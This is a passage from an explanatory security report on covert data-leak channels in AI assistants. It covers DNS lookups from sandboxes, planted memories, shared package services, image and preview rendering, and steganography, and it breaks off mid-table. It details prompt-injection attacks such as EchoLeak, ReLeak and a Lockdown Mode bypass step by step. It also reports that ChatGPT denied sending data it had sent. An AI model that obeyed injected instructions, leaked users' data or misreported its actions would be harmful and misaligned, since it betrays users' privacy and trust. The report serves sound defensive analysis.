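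He also worries that OpenAI may not apply the check everywhere. OpenAI introduced its first safeguard for addresses in December 2023, but he found that its Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. He also found ways around the safeguard and presented some of them at a security conference in 2024. OpenAI strengthened the safeguard around August 2025. A developer who adds a feature to ChatGPT may not know that the check exists, and an unprotected feature could then undo the protection of all the others.

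### Reading from a private cache

Lockdown Mode goes further by removing the live connection. OpenAI's announcement of the mode included a diagram showing a "private web cache" inside a secured boundary and the public web outside it. When the model requests a page, it gets a copy from inside the boundary or nothing. The site's owner cannot see which address the model requested, or whether or when it made the request, so an attacker learns nothing by preparing many addresses in advance.

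Website owners could have observed OpenAI collecting the pages in its cache, but this would reveal something about a user only if the collection depended on what the user's agent requested, for example if a request for a missing page made OpenAI fetch it. OpenAI says that browsing sends no live requests outside its network, which would rule this out. It also warns that search results may be unavailable, as one would expect if the software returns nothing when it has no copy of a page. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement or help page how it fills the cache or how often it refreshes it, so outsiders have to take on trust that the collection doesn't depend on users' requests.

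No public source appears to demonstrate a leak through Lockdown Mode's cached browsing. The bypass of the mode that The Hacker News reported in November 2026 used page previews, a separate feature. The lack of a demonstration is only modest evidence of safety, because the mode is less than a year old and outside researchers can test how cached browsing behaves but cannot inspect the system behind it. The design is a stronger reason for confidence, because the agent's request never reaches the website, so the site's owner cannot extract information from it.

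This confidence extends only to browsing. The cache controls what happens when the model opens a web page, but other parts of an agent may reach the network without opening one.

### Name lookups from a sealed sandbox

ChatGPT can write and run code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet that a user has uploaded. The code runs in a sandbox that OpenAI described as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) showed that data could still leave the sandbox through the Domain Name System (DNS).

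DNS translates computer names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that networks use to deliver data. A program usually has to look up the address before it can connect, so it sends the name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries other servers until it reaches one responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run this server and record the queries it receives.

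A name lookup can carry information, just as a web request can, because the program chooses the name and the query may reach a stranger's server. The program does not need to connect to anything afterwards.

OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from the sandbox, and Check Point confirmed that direct connections to outside computers failed. Name lookups still worked because the environment normally used them. Code in the sandbox contacted only the resolver, which it was allowed to use, and the resolver forwarded the query to outside servers. The resolver was a kind of confused deputy, because it used its own network access on behalf of a program that had none.

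Check Point calls the path a side channel, but it is a covert channel under the definitions used for trusted systems, because the code in the sandbox deliberately sent the data. It resembles the channels that analysts of those systems found in disk quotas and file locks. In each case, a service that programs legitimately needed had an effect that an outsider could observe.

An attacker could start the leak by persuading a user to paste in a prompt that promised, for example, to unlock premium features, or by publishing a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with its creator's instructions. Check Point demonstrated the second method with a GPT that played a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the GPT replied with an ordinary-looking assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the assessment. ChatGPT normally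 asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but it did not here. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said that it had not.

According to Check Point, the model assumed that the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer it should resist. OpenAI's restriction may therefore have made the model less cautious about the one route the restriction did not block.

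The demonstration also shows why a narrow channel can be enough for an agent. Lookups carry little text, so copying out a long medical file would be slow. But a language model can read the file first and send only the conclusion, which may be both the shortest part and the most valuable. An analyst who dismisses a channel as too slow to carry whole documents may therefore underestimate the harm it can do.

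The channel worked in both directions, because the answer to a lookup could bring data back into the sandbox. Check Point used it to send commands to the sandbox and receive the results. These commands did not pass through the conversation, so the model's safety checks did not apply to them.

When Check Point reported the flaw, OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode. Check Point's report does not mention the mode, so it is unclear whether the flaw could be exploited in that mode during that week. Cached browsing would not have prevented it, because the lookups came from the code sandbox, and Lockdown Mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files. Lan and colleagues tested only web requests and left DNS and timing for others to study, so their experiment does not show how well other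 defences would have worked.

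## Stored data: memory and services shared between sessions

The leaks described so far sent data out in the same conversation in which the model read it. An agent that keeps data between conversations can also store something in one and reveal it in another, which may have different restrictions. Lampson's list of possible leaks began with this case, in which a service keeps the customer's data in its own memory until the service's owner next calls it.

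### How ChatGPT's memory works

A language model retains nothing from a conversation once it ends. To give ChatGPT a memory, OpenAI's software stores text outside the model and adds some of it to later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories from details drawn from past chats. A saved memory is a separate entry, such as the user's name or a dietary preference. The user can ask ChatGPT to save it, or ChatGPT can save it unprompted. The details drawn from past chats change over time as ChatGPT updates what it selects as useful. OpenAI's newer "improved memory" keeps a continually updated summary instead of a list of entries.

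Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail and on files ChatGPT has saved in the user's Library. The same fact can therefore exist in several places, and the user has to delete it from each one separately.

| Stored data | How it gets there | How the user removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The user asks for it, or ChatGPT saves a detail it considers useful | Delete the memory itself; deleting the original chat is not enough |
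| Details drawn from past chats | ChatGPT selects and updates them | Turn off the chat history setting, after which OpenAI schedules deletion within 30 days |
| Chat history | It accumulates as the user talks to ChatGPT | Delete the chats; turning memory off leaves them in place |
| Library files | The user uploads or saves them | Delete them from Library |
| Content from connected apps | ChatGPT reads it from the app | Disconnect the app; past chats that used the content remain |

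Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. But the summary may omit details, so finding nothing suspicious in it does not rule out suspicious stored data. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days.

*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, reports that ChatGPT at the time added memories to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, so the model saw them before every response. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve an answer. In both designs, the model reads the stored text in the same sequence as the user's request and may follow it as an instruction.

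Users often want instructions stored in memory to affect later responses. In one of Tenable's tests, ChatGPT's memory contained an instruction to include emojis in its responses. A filter that removed every instruction from memory would also remove preferences like this one.

### When a restriction covers only one session

Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, and a personal user can turn the mode off for a single chat. If a user in Lockdown Mode uploads a document containing hidden instructions, the model could save one of them as a memory. The mode still blocks live web requests in that chat, but if the user later opens a chat without the mode, the model may read the instruction again with the previously blocked tools available. The model could also save a confidential detail in the restricted chat and retrieve it in the unrestricted one.

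The rules would have worked as intended in the first chat, and the user would have no particular reason to distrust the second. Protection so depends on the least restricted session that can read the same memory. A user who never turns Lockdown Mode off avoids this problem. Tenable and Radware published their findings on memory before OpenAI announced the mode, so their findings don't show whether memory could undermine it this way.

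OpenAI already limits how some other conversations use memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes chats that can read existing memories but never create or update them. Locked chats, a separate feature from Lockdown Mode, can also use regular memory, but new messages in them do not influence regular chats. Trusted operating systems applied the same rule to programs handling secrets, which could read unclassified files but not write to them, because a program without clearance might read whatever they wrote.

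A rule like this for Lockdown Mode would let a restricted chat read memory but not add to it. ChatGPT then couldn't save useful information from that chat for later ones. A memory planted in an ordinary chat could still influence the restricted one. To prevent that, the restricted chat would have to use no memory at all, like a temporary chat when the user selects "Unpersonalized".

The protection also ends when a user saves a temporary chat or permanently unlocks a locked one. Either action turns it into a regular chat, and ChatGPT may use its contents to personalise later answers. Any hidden instructions in the chat then become available to memory too.

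OpenAI turns improved memory off by default in its healthcare and regulated workspaces. If an administrator makes it available, members can choose project-only memory. Chats in a project can then draw on one another, but not on chats outside the project, and outside chats cannot draw on them. This limits how far a planted memory or a private detail can spread, although it can still spread between chats in the project.

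### How researchers planted lasting memories

An attacker can steal private data from memory or store hostile instructions in it. Johann Rehberger gave an early demonstration of stored instructions in September 2024. He planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app keep sending the user's conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI closed that route for sending data out, but web pages and documents could still prompt ChatGPT to save memories.

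Tenable found that by 2025 ChatGPT left the reading of web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories or conversation. SearchGPT ignored a memory about emojis, which suggests that the separation worked. But ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answers and could follow instructions in them, so a malicious page could change ChatGPT's memories by getting SearchGPT to include instructions in its answer.

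In Tenable's demonstration with GPT-4o, the planted memory made ChatGPT leak private information with every later response, in any conversation. ChatGPT displayed a message that it had updated its memory, so an attentive user might have noticed. OpenAI's separation stopped the browsing model from reading memories but not from influencing what ChatGPT saved to memory. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it found, and confirmed that several others could still be exploited with GPT-5.

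Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two further barriers. Once ChatGPT had used a connected app in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat. This made it harder for a malicious email to plant a memory, since ChatGPT read email through a connected app. ChatGPT also could not open web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory.

However, Radware found that the rule worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected app afterwards. An uploaded file did not count as a connected app, and instructions in a file could make ChatGPT create, change or delete memories.

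Radware's attack needed the user to share a malicious file only once. ChatGPT saved two instructions from the file in its memory. One made it check the user's mailbox for the attacker's instructions whenever the user wrote a message, and the other made it store in memory any sensitive information the user shared later. The web addresses used to steal the data were in an email, so the rule against opening addresses from memory did not stop the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws in December 2025.

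Radware also showed that a planted memory can do harm without exfiltration, so blocking exfiltration channels would not stop it. The researchers manipulated a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

Radware's demonstrations sent the data out through web requests, and Tenable's used content in the displayed answer. Memory made the attacks last longer and gave the attacker more to steal, but memories belong to one account and outsiders normally cannot read them, so the attacks needed another route to get the data out.

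Ordinary use can still carry remembered details to other people. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use these details to improve a web search, for example by adding the user's location to a search for restaurants. An answer can also reflect something from memory, and the user may then share the conversation. OpenAI leaves the list of memory sources out of shared conversations, but any remembered detail in the answer remains.

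### Recording where a memory came from

One defence against planted memories is to record the origin (provenance) of each entry. ChatGPT offers a partial version of this through a "Sources" list below an answer, which can show which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to it. The user may be able to open the source, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. Some versions of ChatGPT also keep a version history of saved memories, which could help a user see when an entry changed.

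These tools are more useful for investigating an attack than for stopping one. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped a response. The list also appears below the finished answer, when a misled model may already have sent data out.

Stopping a planted memory from causing a leak would require a record of what the model was reading when it saved the entry. Software outside the model could keep this record and act on it. For example, it could mark a memory as untrusted if a stranger's document was in the conversation when it was saved, and then deny live web access to any chat that read that memory. This would be a form of information-flow control, in which a system labels data by sensitivity or trust and blocks flows that the labels forbid. The rule would work even if the model did not recognise the memory as malicious.

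The main difficulty is that the labels would spread. People often ask ChatGPT about web pages and documents, so many harmless memories would come from conversations containing untrusted text. Each of these memories would restrict any later chat that used it. A designer could relax the rule for memories that look harmless, but a person or a model would have to judge which ones do, and a model could be fooled.

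Improved memory would make labelling harder because its summary can combine details from many conversations. If one conversation contained untrusted text, the software would have to treat the whole summary as untrusted or track where each part came from. A list of separate memories is easier to label and easier for a user to check, but it may give a less useful picture of the user's current circumstances.

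### Files shared between custom GPTs

ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are sandboxes with their own files and running programs. These containers also store data, and users have less control over them than over memory. In early 2024, Rehberger's *ChatGPT* (Embrace The Red) described a flaw in how ChatGPT assigned containers.

ChatGPT gave each user a separate container, but all the custom GPTs a person used shared that container. If someone uploaded a spreadsheet of their finances to ChatGPT and then used a stranger's custom GPT that could run code, that GPT could read or overwrite the spreadsheet. The flaw also affected people who built private GPTs, because when such a GPT ran code, ChatGPT copied its reference files into the shared container, where the user's other GPTs could reach them.

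ChatGPT erased the files when it reset the container after a period of inactivity, but users could not tell when this would happen. Rehberger's usual way of forcing a reset had stopped working. Google's Bard did not seem to share data between chats in this way.

Rehberger reported the flaw in early November 2023, and OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem. He published his findings more than 90 days later, after OpenAI did not answer his questions about progress. By then OpenAI had turned off code execution by default for new GPTs. Rehberger recommended giving every GPT session its own container. OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024.

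### A package service shared between accounts

Separate containers can still exchange data if they share a service that stores it. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found such a service in ChatGPT, and Check Point Research published his report, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, on 8 September 2026.

The service delivered software packages, which are ready-made code that other programs use. To avoid giving its containers direct internet access, OpenAI routed their package requests through an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, a product for storing and distributing packages. Containers from different accounts could not contact one another, but they could all reach this service.

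According to TechRadar, the service let containers attach text or binary properties to an item in the package store. Any container could read the properties another had written. Check Point confirmed this by writing a property from one account's container and reading it in full from another account's container moments later. The researchers split data that was too large for one property across several.

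An attacker still had to get the victim's ChatGPT to use the channel. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation containing one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its configuration. One ordinary message from the victim could then start the attack. While answering it, ChatGPT collected a task from the attacker through the package service, carried it out with the victim's permissions, and returned the result through the same service.

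Check Point demonstrated the attack on a victim who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT. While answering a single message, ChatGPT read the victim's email and passed data from it to the attacker's session. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only visible sign was a label beside the answer. ChatGPT recorded the label only after it had read the data.

The data moved between containers inside OpenAI's systems and arrived in an ordinary ChatGPT account, so the attacker needed no outside server and a check on web addresses would have had nothing to examine. An employer would also have struggled to spot the theft because, as Security Arsenal points out, nearly every company that restricts web traffic permits connections to OpenAI. Lockdown Mode's cached browsing alone would not have blocked this path, but on personal accounts the mode's block on live app access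 would probably have prevented access to the victim's mailbox.

The potential damage depended on what the victim had connected to ChatGPT. Gulf News' *Users are urged to be careful about what they connect to AI* notes that someone who had connected no email or other services had less to lose, although the attack could still reach previous conversations and files in the working environment. Security Arsenal knew of no confirmed use of the attack against real victims when it wrote about the flaw. The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory service involved.

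According to medianet, Check Point said it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company said both cases originated in the same shared internal service.

### Why both flaws are storage channels

Like the Unix directory, both flaws let one party change a stored value that another could observe. The value was a file in the shared container in one case and a property in the package service in the other. Both flaws also crossed a boundary meant to keep data apart. A stranger's GPT should not have had access to files the user gave to ChatGPT, and one account should not have received data from another.

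The package service closely matches the classical description of a covert channel. The misled model in the victim's account was the sender, and the attacker's session was the receiver. The property they shared was a variable in a service that OpenAI trusted to supply packages without breaking the containers' isolation. The two sides also needed a way to synchronise, which the victim's next message provided by prompting ChatGPT to check for a task.

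The shared container is harder to classify. If a malicious GPT read a spreadsheet that the user had left there, no sender cooperated in the leak, and an analyst might call it an ordinary access-control failure. The container was a covert channel in the stricter sense if one GPT deliberately left data there for another to collect.

Both channels could carry far more data at a time than the directory's single bit, because files and properties can hold text.

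Giving each GPT session its own container would remove the channel Rehberger found, because the shared files were inside the container. The same change would not have stopped Bukhteyev's attack, which worked between containers that were already separate. The weakness there was in a service the containers legitimately used, as with the DNS flaw Check Point Research reported in March.

To find such a weakness in advance, a designer would have to list everything the containers share and which of them can change or read each stored value. Analysts of trusted operating systems recorded this information in a table called a shared resource matrix. Package properties should have stood out in such a table, because a container needs to download packages but has no obvious need to attach data to them. Giving containers read-only access to the service would have closed this channel and kept package delivery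 working. But the designer would have had to know that the properties existed, and they were probably easy to overlook because OpenAI was using the product only to deliver packages.

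## Displayed output: links, loaded images and page previews

The application that displays a language model's output may turn some of the text into links, images or working web pages, which can make the user's computer contact a server. A model with no network access can therefore still leak data if the application has access.

### From the model's text to the user's screen

Models usually format their answers in Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, links and images. The application renders the Markdown, meaning that it reads these marks and builds the display from them. Many chat interfaces render more than Markdown. *Flama* (2026), a paper on a software framework for machine learning services, describes a chat page that also draws formulas and diagrams and colours program code.

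Markdown usually represents an image by the address where the picture is stored. When the answer appears, the browser requests the picture from that address without asking the user. The server's owner then receives whatever a misled model has put in the address. Because the request comes from the user's computer, it also reveals the computer's IP address.

The model is the sender and the server's owner is the receiver. The renderer is a confused deputy because it uses the user's network access to act on text from a model that may have no network access of its own. It is also part of the trusted computing base (TCB), since the policy fails if the renderer makes a forbidden request.

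Blocking all traffic from the computers that run a provider's model does not affect what a browser does on the user's laptop. But an employer has a better chance of recording this kind of leak than one like ShadowLeak, which left from OpenAI's servers, because the request comes from the employee's own browser. The request may still be hard to pick out among the many images that a browser loads in a day.

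Many applications also display an answer while the model is still writing it. The browser may then request an image before the answer is complete, so a filter that inspects only finished answers could act too late.

Web developers have dealt for decades with a similar flaw called cross-site scripting. If a website copies a visitor's comment into a page without checking it, the comment can contain a program that runs in other visitors' browsers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares this with careless handling of a model's output. In cross-site scripting the attacker supplies the harmful code directly, whereas a language model can generate it from the attacker's instructions in ordinary language, so a check for code in the incoming text may find none.

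### Links that the user must click

A link in an answer leaks data only when someone opens it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and put it into a link in invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data out. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July.

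The need for a click gives only modest protection, because the link appears in an answer the user asked for, from an assistant their employer provides, and the visible text can be harmless. In June 2026, researchers disclosed another one-click flaw in the same product (Underhill, 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). It exposed company files and two-factor login codes, according to *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026).

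### Images that load by themselves

Images can leak data without a click. In late 2025, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) called leaks through Markdown images a well-known vulnerability that researchers had documented in various systems.

Other parts of the display may load images even when Markdown images are blocked. *Takedown* (2025) reports that one coding agent had a built-in diagram tool that could fetch an external image as part of a diagram. The agent rendered diagrams without asking the user for approval. Closing this route requires checking every format the application can render.

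### EchoLeak

The best-known leak through an image is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. The attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved the email when the victim later asked it a question, the instructions could make it collect other private data and send that data out.

Microsoft had several protections against this, and *EchoLeak* (2025) traces how the attack passed each one:

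1. A classifier looked for prompt injection in incoming content. The researchers worded the email so that it seemed harmless.
2. A filter looked for links in Copilot's answers. It did not recognise one of the ways to write a link, which was enough for an attack that needed a click.
3. The researchers used an image instead, which the browser tried to load automatically. Microsoft's content security policy stopped it. This is a list, sent with a web page, of the servers from which the browser may load content.
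4. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted this permitted service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

The content security policy worked as Microsoft had configured it, and the browser never contacted a forbidden server. But the policy controls only the browser's own requests. Once Microsoft allowed a server that fetches outside content, the security of the display also depended on that server, which made it part of the trusted computing base (TCB).

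Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scored the attack as needing no action from the user. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and knew of no attack on customers. The paper attributes such failures to the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

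### ReLeak, eighteen months later

Cato Networks acquired Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team kept studying Copilot. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more ways to steal data from Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each attack begins with an email that the victim doesn't have to open. Copilot reads the email while answering an ordinary work question and follows the instructions inside.

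| Feature | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Images in answers | The browser loaded an image through Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose servers passed the data to an outside server | 15 November 2026 |
| Files that Copilot creates | Microsoft's background processing of a saved file contacted an outside server | 11 November 2026 |
| Code interpreter | Code running in the sandbox sent the data out directly | 17 September 2026 |

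The image route closely resembles EchoLeak, in which the browser also contacted a Microsoft service that then contacted the attacker. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that the flaw disclosed in June had used a similar path through Bing, though it required a click. Microsoft received the ReLeak findings between 29 July and 20 August, so Bing could still forward data at least six weeks after the earlier disclosure. This suggests that Microsoft had dealt with particular attacks without stopping its permitted services from forwarding data to outside servers.

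The route through generated files did not require anything to appear on the user's screen. Copilot could create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in it. Microsoft's servers process files that users keep in its storage services, OneDrive and SharePoint, and this processing sent the data out. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Blocking images in the chat window would not have prevented the leak, and an employer who monitored only the conversation could have missed it.

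The flaw in the code interpreter, which is not a display feature, resembles the DNS leak from ChatGPT's sandbox. Microsoft had guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. The flaw's severity rating rose from an initial 7.4 to 8.6.

Microsoft took roughly 4 to 7 weeks to fix the code interpreter flaw and 12 to 16 weeks to fix the other two. The longer delay might be because forwarding images and processing saved files are ordinary services that other products may rely on. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. Cato knew of no attacks on customers but judged that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, because Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions.

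Cato's researchers used AI agents to help find the flaws. The agents generated tests, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Attackers can use the same approach, so vendors have less reason to expect an obscure route to stay undiscovered.

ReLeak affected Copilot in normal use, so it does not show how well a locked-down agent would have resisted the attack. The evidence on locked-down agents comes from ChatGPT.

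### The page preview that bypassed Lockdown Mode

OpenAI added web page previews to ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month it announced Lockdown Mode. When the model writes the code for a page, the user can see the page working inside the chat. A preview is riskier than an image because it runs a program, which a misled model may have written.

OpenAI had anticipated the danger and ran the preview in a sandbox that kept the page from accessing ChatGPT's cookies (small files used, for example, to keep a user logged in) and other stored data. ChatGPT also asked the user for approval before the page could load anything from outside or open a new window.

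Alexey Bukhteyev, who also found the shared package service, discovered a flaw in how the preview handled pop-up windows. A page could open a window outside the sandbox, where neither its restrictions nor Lockdown Mode's applied. The window could send data to an attacker's server. Check Point disclosed the flaw on 5 November 2026.

An attacker could deliver the page through a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared conversation. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the action needed after that depended on the platform.

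| Platform | To open the window | To download malware from it |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop app (ChatGPT Classic) | No click | One click on a link |
| Web browser | One click inside the preview | No further click |

The difference arose because browsers normally block pop-ups that the user didn't request, whereas the desktop app let the preview open one by itself. In Check Point's demonstration on the desktop app, a malicious custom GPT sent the conversation to the researchers' server as the victim chatted with it, without the victim seeing a warning or approving anything.

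Security companies call this a zero-click attack, but the victim still had to start using the attacker's GPT. EchoLeak and ReLeak required less, because an attacker needed only the victim's email address to send the message. The people most likely to use Lockdown Mode may be more careful than most about strangers' GPTs, but they are also attractive targets, and an attacker may be willing to take the time to persuade one of them.

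Besides stealing conversations, the researchers could use the flaw to present malware as a ChatGPT update, because the pop-up kept ChatGPT's icon while the attacker chose its title and contents. They could also sign the user out of the app and show a fake login page. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, adds that someone who opened a shared conversation in a browser was at risk even without an account. He advises people not to treat a shared conversation as a safe document, because it can contain a working web page.

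On 18 September, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the preview's permission to open pop-ups. Check Point repeated its tests, and the technique no longer worked. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Check Point reported no real attacks and did not say when the flaw first appeared. Users were exposed for at most about seven months, because the preview had existed only that long.

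OpenAI had recognised that displayed content could leak data, since Lockdown Mode already restricted images in answers. But the mode left previews on and relied on the preview's sandbox to contain them. Brinsa argues that a customer who accepts a slower, more limited product is entitled to have that choice honoured everywhere their data can go. Meeting this standard would be demanding, because the vendor would have to review the mode whenever it added a feature. The timing of the preview's release suggests that such reviews are necessary.

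The account takeover that Parameter Labs described a week earlier involved a different failure in the same component. According to The Hacker News, the attacker's code ran as though it were part of ChatGPT's own site, with access to the victim's logged-in session. These two serious flaws suggest that it is difficult to run code from a model safely inside a chat application, though two are too few to establish a pattern.

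### What display defences cost

The simplest defence is to show the answer as plain text. The application neutralises any markup, so the browser displays the characters of an image address without loading the image. This works against links, images and previews, and the designer does not have to anticipate every way of writing a link. But the user loses formatted tables, readable formulas and pictures. An attacker could still ask the user to copy an address into a browser, and another program may turn the address back into a link if the user pastes the answer there. Plain text also does not stop data from being hidden in the wording.

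A designer can keep most of the formatting and remove only the links. *Trust No AI* records that Amazon did this after researchers found that its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, could leak data. Removing links is a bigger loss for a research assistant, because links let the user check its sources. OpenAI does not list links in answers among the features that Lockdown Mode restricts. Its separate warnings about unfamiliar addresses may catch some dangerous links, but they depend on the user reading them and deciding well.

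Blocking remote images is a narrower measure. Email programs have long offered it, because a remote image can reveal to the sender that someone has opened the message. An agent's user loses photographs and charts from the web, which matters little to someone who mainly works with text. The measure does not affect links or previews. It also works only in software where the designer has applied it, and the route through Copilot's generated files ran through software that most people would not think of as a display.

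With a list of permitted servers, the application can still show images from its own storage and from chosen partners, and the browser enforces the list whatever the model writes. The main weakness, which EchoLeak and ReLeak exposed, is that a permitted server may fetch outside content on someone else's behalf. To make the list reliable, the vendor has to find every such server and either remove it or limit what it will fetch. That can be hard for a company like Microsoft, whose preview and search services exist to fetch outside content. One compromise would be to let a forwarding server load only addresses that were already public, as OpenAI does for its agents' web requests, although the choice among those addresses could still carry some information.

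Previews need stronger isolation because they run code. A sandbox with no network access and no ability to open windows would block the routes Check Point used, but it would also break pages that need outside maps, fonts or data. Asking the user for approval keeps those pages working, but the user may not understand the request. Even a strict sandbox depends on correct permissions, and OpenAI's approval check did not make up for permissions that were too loose.

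A vendor could avoid these difficulties by switching previews off in a locked-down mode. Users who rarely ask for web pages would lose little. But those who need to see a page might save the code and open it in an ordinary browser, where the page could contact outside servers without the preview's restrictions.

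## Generated images and text as carriers of hidden data

An answer displayed as plain text, with no links, remote images or previews, can still contain data that its reader does not notice, and so can an image that the agent generates. A filter on network requests cannot stop this, because the data is inside output that the agent is allowed to produce.

### Why there is room for extra data

A vast number of images would satisfy a request for a picture of a harbour at dusk, and some differ so slightly in colour that no viewer could tell them apart. A two-line summary can also be worded well in many ways. If the choice among these options depends on a secret, a recipient who knows what to look for can recover it. This is steganography, the practice of hiding a message in harmless-looking content.

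AI companies openly use the same capacity for hidden data when they add watermarks to show where content came from. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google DeepMind has used to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. Software adds an invisible pattern to a finished picture, and a matching program detects it later. The pattern can also hold a short message, and Google designed it to survive everyday changes such as compression and resizing. A longer message makes the pattern either easier to see or easier to destroy. Pictures with little detail, such as logos and sparse drawings, are especially hard to mark invisibly.

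OpenAI added the same kind of watermark to its images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Text can carry a watermark too, because a language model often has several plausible choices for the next token. Anthropic's watermark for Claude influences those choices to leave a statistical pattern, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains.

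These watermarks record where content came from and don't leak the user's secrets, but they show that ordinary pictures and sentences can carry data that people don't notice. Steganography can carry more data than a watermark in the same text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the highest-capacity text watermarks hold only about one bit per block of text, because they have to survive editing. Steganography that assumes nobody will edit the text can approach the theoretical maximum capacity, which depends on how unpredictable the text is.

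### Who receives the output

Hidden data leaks only if someone who is not entitled to it sees the output. A generated image that only the user sees therefore reveals nothing to an attacker, whatever it contains, whereas a remote image can leak data when the browser requests it from an outsider's server.

A user who publishes the picture or sends it to someone else delivers the hidden data without knowing it. Checking the picture first would not help because it looks normal. The same can happen when a user shares a conversation containing an answer whose wording encodes a secret.

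OpenAI advises administrators to judge an app's write actions by who could see the effect, and the same test works for generated images and text. The risk of a hidden data leak is low when someone asks an agent about their own medical records and keeps the answers. It is higher when someone uses an agent with access to confidential files to draft public statements, because strangers regularly see the output.

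*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant on a user's device that can read private health records and delegates a routine task to an agent in the cloud. If an attacker has compromised the assistant, its messages to the cloud agent could signal whether a record contains a particular diagnosis without mentioning it, and the cloud agent would still complete the task.

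### A monitor for outgoing messages

The best steganography leaves no statistical trace, so some defenders clean all content instead of trying to detect hidden data. For example, *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025), which focuses mainly on malware, proposes that security gateways treat every incoming image as untrusted and remove anything hidden in it.

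*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies this approach to what an agent sends out. Metere assumes that an attacker has already misled the agent and knows about the defence. Metere works for Enclawed, describes the monitor as "production-ready" in the company's product, and so has a commercial interest in the results.

Text passes through a fixed series of filters. The first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters with standard ones and puts data fields in a fixed order, without making the text less useful to the reader. Later filters standardise spacing and punctuation, and replace synonyms and alternative grammatical forms with a single version. A second language model can also rephrase the whole message. The monitor also estimates how many hidden bits a message might contain and counts them towards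 a cumulative limit for that destination. Once the limit is reached, the monitor can delay or block further suspicious messages.

The image filter rounds each colour value to one of 64 levels instead of the usual 256, a change too small for most people to see. The audio filter removes sounds that people cannot hear and sounds that are very faint compared with the loudest. Neither filter changes a file that has a digital signature from an approved producer. Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish real speech or music from data converted into audible sound, so the monitor checks who made the file. But an attacker who takes over an approved producer can make it sign any file until the producer restarts.

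Metere tested the monitor with fifteen encoders, programs that hide data in a message, image, sound or sending pattern. Each had a matching decoder that tried to recover the data after filtering.

| Where the encoder hid data | What got through by default | What got through with every filter enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields (five encoders) | Nothing | Nothing |
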